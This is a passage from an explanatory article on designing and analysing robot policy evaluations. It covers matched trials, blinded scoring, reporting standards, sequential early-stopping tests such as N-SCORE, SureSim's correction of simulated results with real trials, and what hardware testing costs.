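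The team counts collisions while the robot practises in one room, then tests all 15 policies in that room and in another that is new to all of them. Any recalibration applies to every version. A computer sets the order of the trials, mixing the versions within each session, and the operator is not told which one is running. The team places obstacles on floor marks and uses a contact sensor to determine what counts as a collision. It counts every emergency stop as a failure and also reports these stops separately.

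Running each policy once in each of the 20 obstacle layouts per room takes 600 trials, or 30 hours at three minutes each. This gives every version 100 trials per room, each paired with a trial in which another version with the same starting policy faced the same layout.

Matching trials in this way can reduce the number needed. Only the layouts where one policy succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs can distinguish success rates of 50% and 70% if the two policies have different outcomes in 30% of the pairs. Without matching, it would take 93 trials of each policy. If the outcomes differ in half of the pairs, matching does not reduce the number of trials.

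By the same calculation, 100 pairs would be enough to detect a gain in success of about 15 percentage points. The gain would have to be somewhat larger if the calculation allowed for the similarity between trials of the same policy. 100 pairs would still be too few to detect a fall in collisions from 8% to 2%.

### Clear reporting

Several of these precautions come from Kress-Gazit and colleagues, who recommend mixing the policies within a session and not telling the scorer which one is running. They want the designer of the robot's behaviour to define success in writing before the tests and someone else to score them, because a second person is more likely to notice gaps in the definition. They also ask researchers to report the number of trials, when they took place, how the starting conditions compare with those in training, and how the robot failed.

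One demonstration of the rules compared two policies for placing an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and the second in 14. These success rates were too close to distinguish the policies, but descriptions of the failures showed that they went wrong at different stages. Six of the first policy's seven failures came from not grasping the bar or dropping it early. The second policy picked up the bar every time, and all six of its failures came afterwards, when it moved away from the tray or put the bar down somewhere else.

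A description of how a policy fails may be more useful for judging safety than its success rate. Two navigation policies could each fail in 7 of 20 trials, one by stopping too far from obstacles and the other by hitting them. However, the energy-bar test did not count collisions with other objects as failures. A clearly stated definition of success lets readers see this omission, but the success rate still doesn't account for those collisions.

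Abuelsamen points out that the rules do not set a minimum number of trials. In another of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' examples, two pancake-flipping policies succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 trials. They calculated an 11% chance that the policy with the lower score was actually better. With ten times as many trials and the same success rates, that chance would have been close to zero.

### Stopping once the answer is clear

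If a team tries to save time by checking the results as they come in and stopping when the difference looks convincing, an ordinary test is more likely to give a false alarm, because each check is another chance to get a low p-value by luck. Five evenly spaced checks raise the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced N-SCORE, a test that allows a check after every pair of trials. It uses the same kind of imaginary bet as Tangri and Calliess's Dejavu, with a stake that again starts at 1 and has to reach 20. After each pair of trials, the stake changes as follows:

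new stake = old stake × [1 + ξ(score after retraining − score before retraining)]

Scores range from 0 to 1. The share of the stake that the program risks, ξ, is also between 0 and 1 and is chosen using only earlier results. With ξ = 0.5, the stake is multiplied by 1.5 when the retrained policy succeeds and the old one fails in the same pair. After eight such pairs in a row, the stake reaches 25.6 and the team can stop.

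The test also works with graded scores. Suppose neither policy reaches the goal, but the old one gets 30% of the way and the retrained one gets 90%. The pair is a tie if scored as success or failure, but scores of 0.3 and 0.9 multiply the stake by 1.3.

Snyder and colleagues applied the test to existing results from five tasks in which real robots handled objects. Each task compared two policies with 50 trials apiece, making 500 trials across the five tasks. The best sequential test for plain success and failure would have needed 376 of these trials, and N-SCORE with graded scores would have needed 286. On an apple-cutting task, the success-and-failure test was still undecided after 50 trials of each policy, while N-SCORE reached a decision after 29. In a set of five simulated tasks, N-SCORE needed 598 trials instead of 2,000.

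On hardware, stopping early saved 124 trials when each trial was scored only as a success or failure, and graded scores saved another 90. An older sequential method given the same graded scores needed only 260 trials, so the saving did not depend on N-SCORE in particular.

Graded scores can mislead in obstacle avoidance, because a robot that covers 90% of the route and then hits someone would score 0.9. The score would have to measure safety instead, for example by the smallest distance to an obstacle during the run. Early stopping also leaves fewer trials in which to observe rare collisions. If a test of progress ended after 12 collision-free trials of the retrained policy, the true collision rate could still be as high as 22%. The test's guarantee also assumes that trials are independent and that conditions stay the same, so it would not hold if the laboratory were rearranged.

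### Adding simulated trials

Simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator can be badly wrong about a policy. Abuelsamen cites a robot arm policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and in 47 of 50 on the real arm. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed a method called SureSim that uses a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Each real trial has a simulated partner with the same object and starting position. The estimate is

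real success rate ≈ average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated layouts. In the 60 layouts that the team also tries on the robot, it succeeds 95% of the time in simulation and 85% in reality. Those 60 layouts were evidently easier than average, so 85% overstates how often the robot would succeed across all 1,000. SureSim subtracts the 10-point gap between simulation and reality from 90% and estimates 80%.

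A constant error in the simulator does no harm, because the correction removes it. But the simulator has to predict which layouts are hard, because the method helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores themselves. If real and simulated scores are equally variable, their correlation must be above 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on an arm that picked up toy kitchen items and placed them in a target area. For a policy trained only on a tomato and tested on many other objects, the correlation was 0.72, and SureSim reduced the hardware trials needed for an equally precise estimate by more than 25%. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was more than 20%. When they tested the second policy from only three of its four starting positions, the correlation was about −0.05 and SureSim did not reduce the number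 of trials needed.

The researchers tried to make the simulated and real trials agree by using the same random numbers in both and averaging each simulated result over 20 starting points within a 2-centimetre square. The simulator still could not predict how the real arm's results would differ between the three starting positions, because all three were easy and the arm did well from each, leaving only small differences.

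The same difficulty arises with a robot that seldom collides. If it hits something in 5% of layouts both in simulation and in reality, the correlation exceeds 0.5 only if more than half of the real collisions happen in layouts where it also collided in simulation. A team would also have to measure the correlation again after physical retraining, because the policy would have adapted to real conditions that differ from the simulator's.

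### The cost of hardware trials

Many roboticists would call such standards unrealistic. Real trials take staff time and wear out equipment, and a small study can still reveal a large effect. In Abuelsamen's example, comparing two policies for a robot hand on three tasks, including tests with unfamiliar objects, would take 942 trials, or about 16 hours at one minute each, before any repairs or scoring. That is a lot for one paper, but in 2020 an automatic supervision program allowed Chaffre and colleagues to run 4,500 real navigation trials.

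The air-hockey results show that a large effect can be clear even in a small sample. The robot's scoring rate fell from 87% in simulation to 12% on the real table. With only ten shots in each setting, nine goals in simulation and one on the table would give a p-value of about 0.001. The recovery to 71% after retraining is just as clear. With 100 shots per test, the intervals are 7% to 20% before retraining and 61% to 79% after it.

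More training in simulation would probably not have produced the same recovery, because Liu and colleagues had already trained the policy there until it stopped improving. But the 3,000 practice shots appear to come from a single training run on one table, so it is unclear how often another run would do as well.

Smaller changes in the same experiment are much less certain. After the first 500 practice shots, the policy scored less often than at the start. If both tests had 100 shots, a drop from 12% would be statistically significant under Fisher's test only if the rate fell to 3% or less. The early decline fits what other researchers have seen, but this experiment alone does not establish it.

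Comparisons based on few trials are least able to detect improvement in robots that are already fairly safe, because the possible improvement is small. Lucchi and colleagues' robot had five collisions in 100 trials. Suppose they had retrained it and it had then completed another 100 trials without a collision. The difference would still have a p-value of 0.06.
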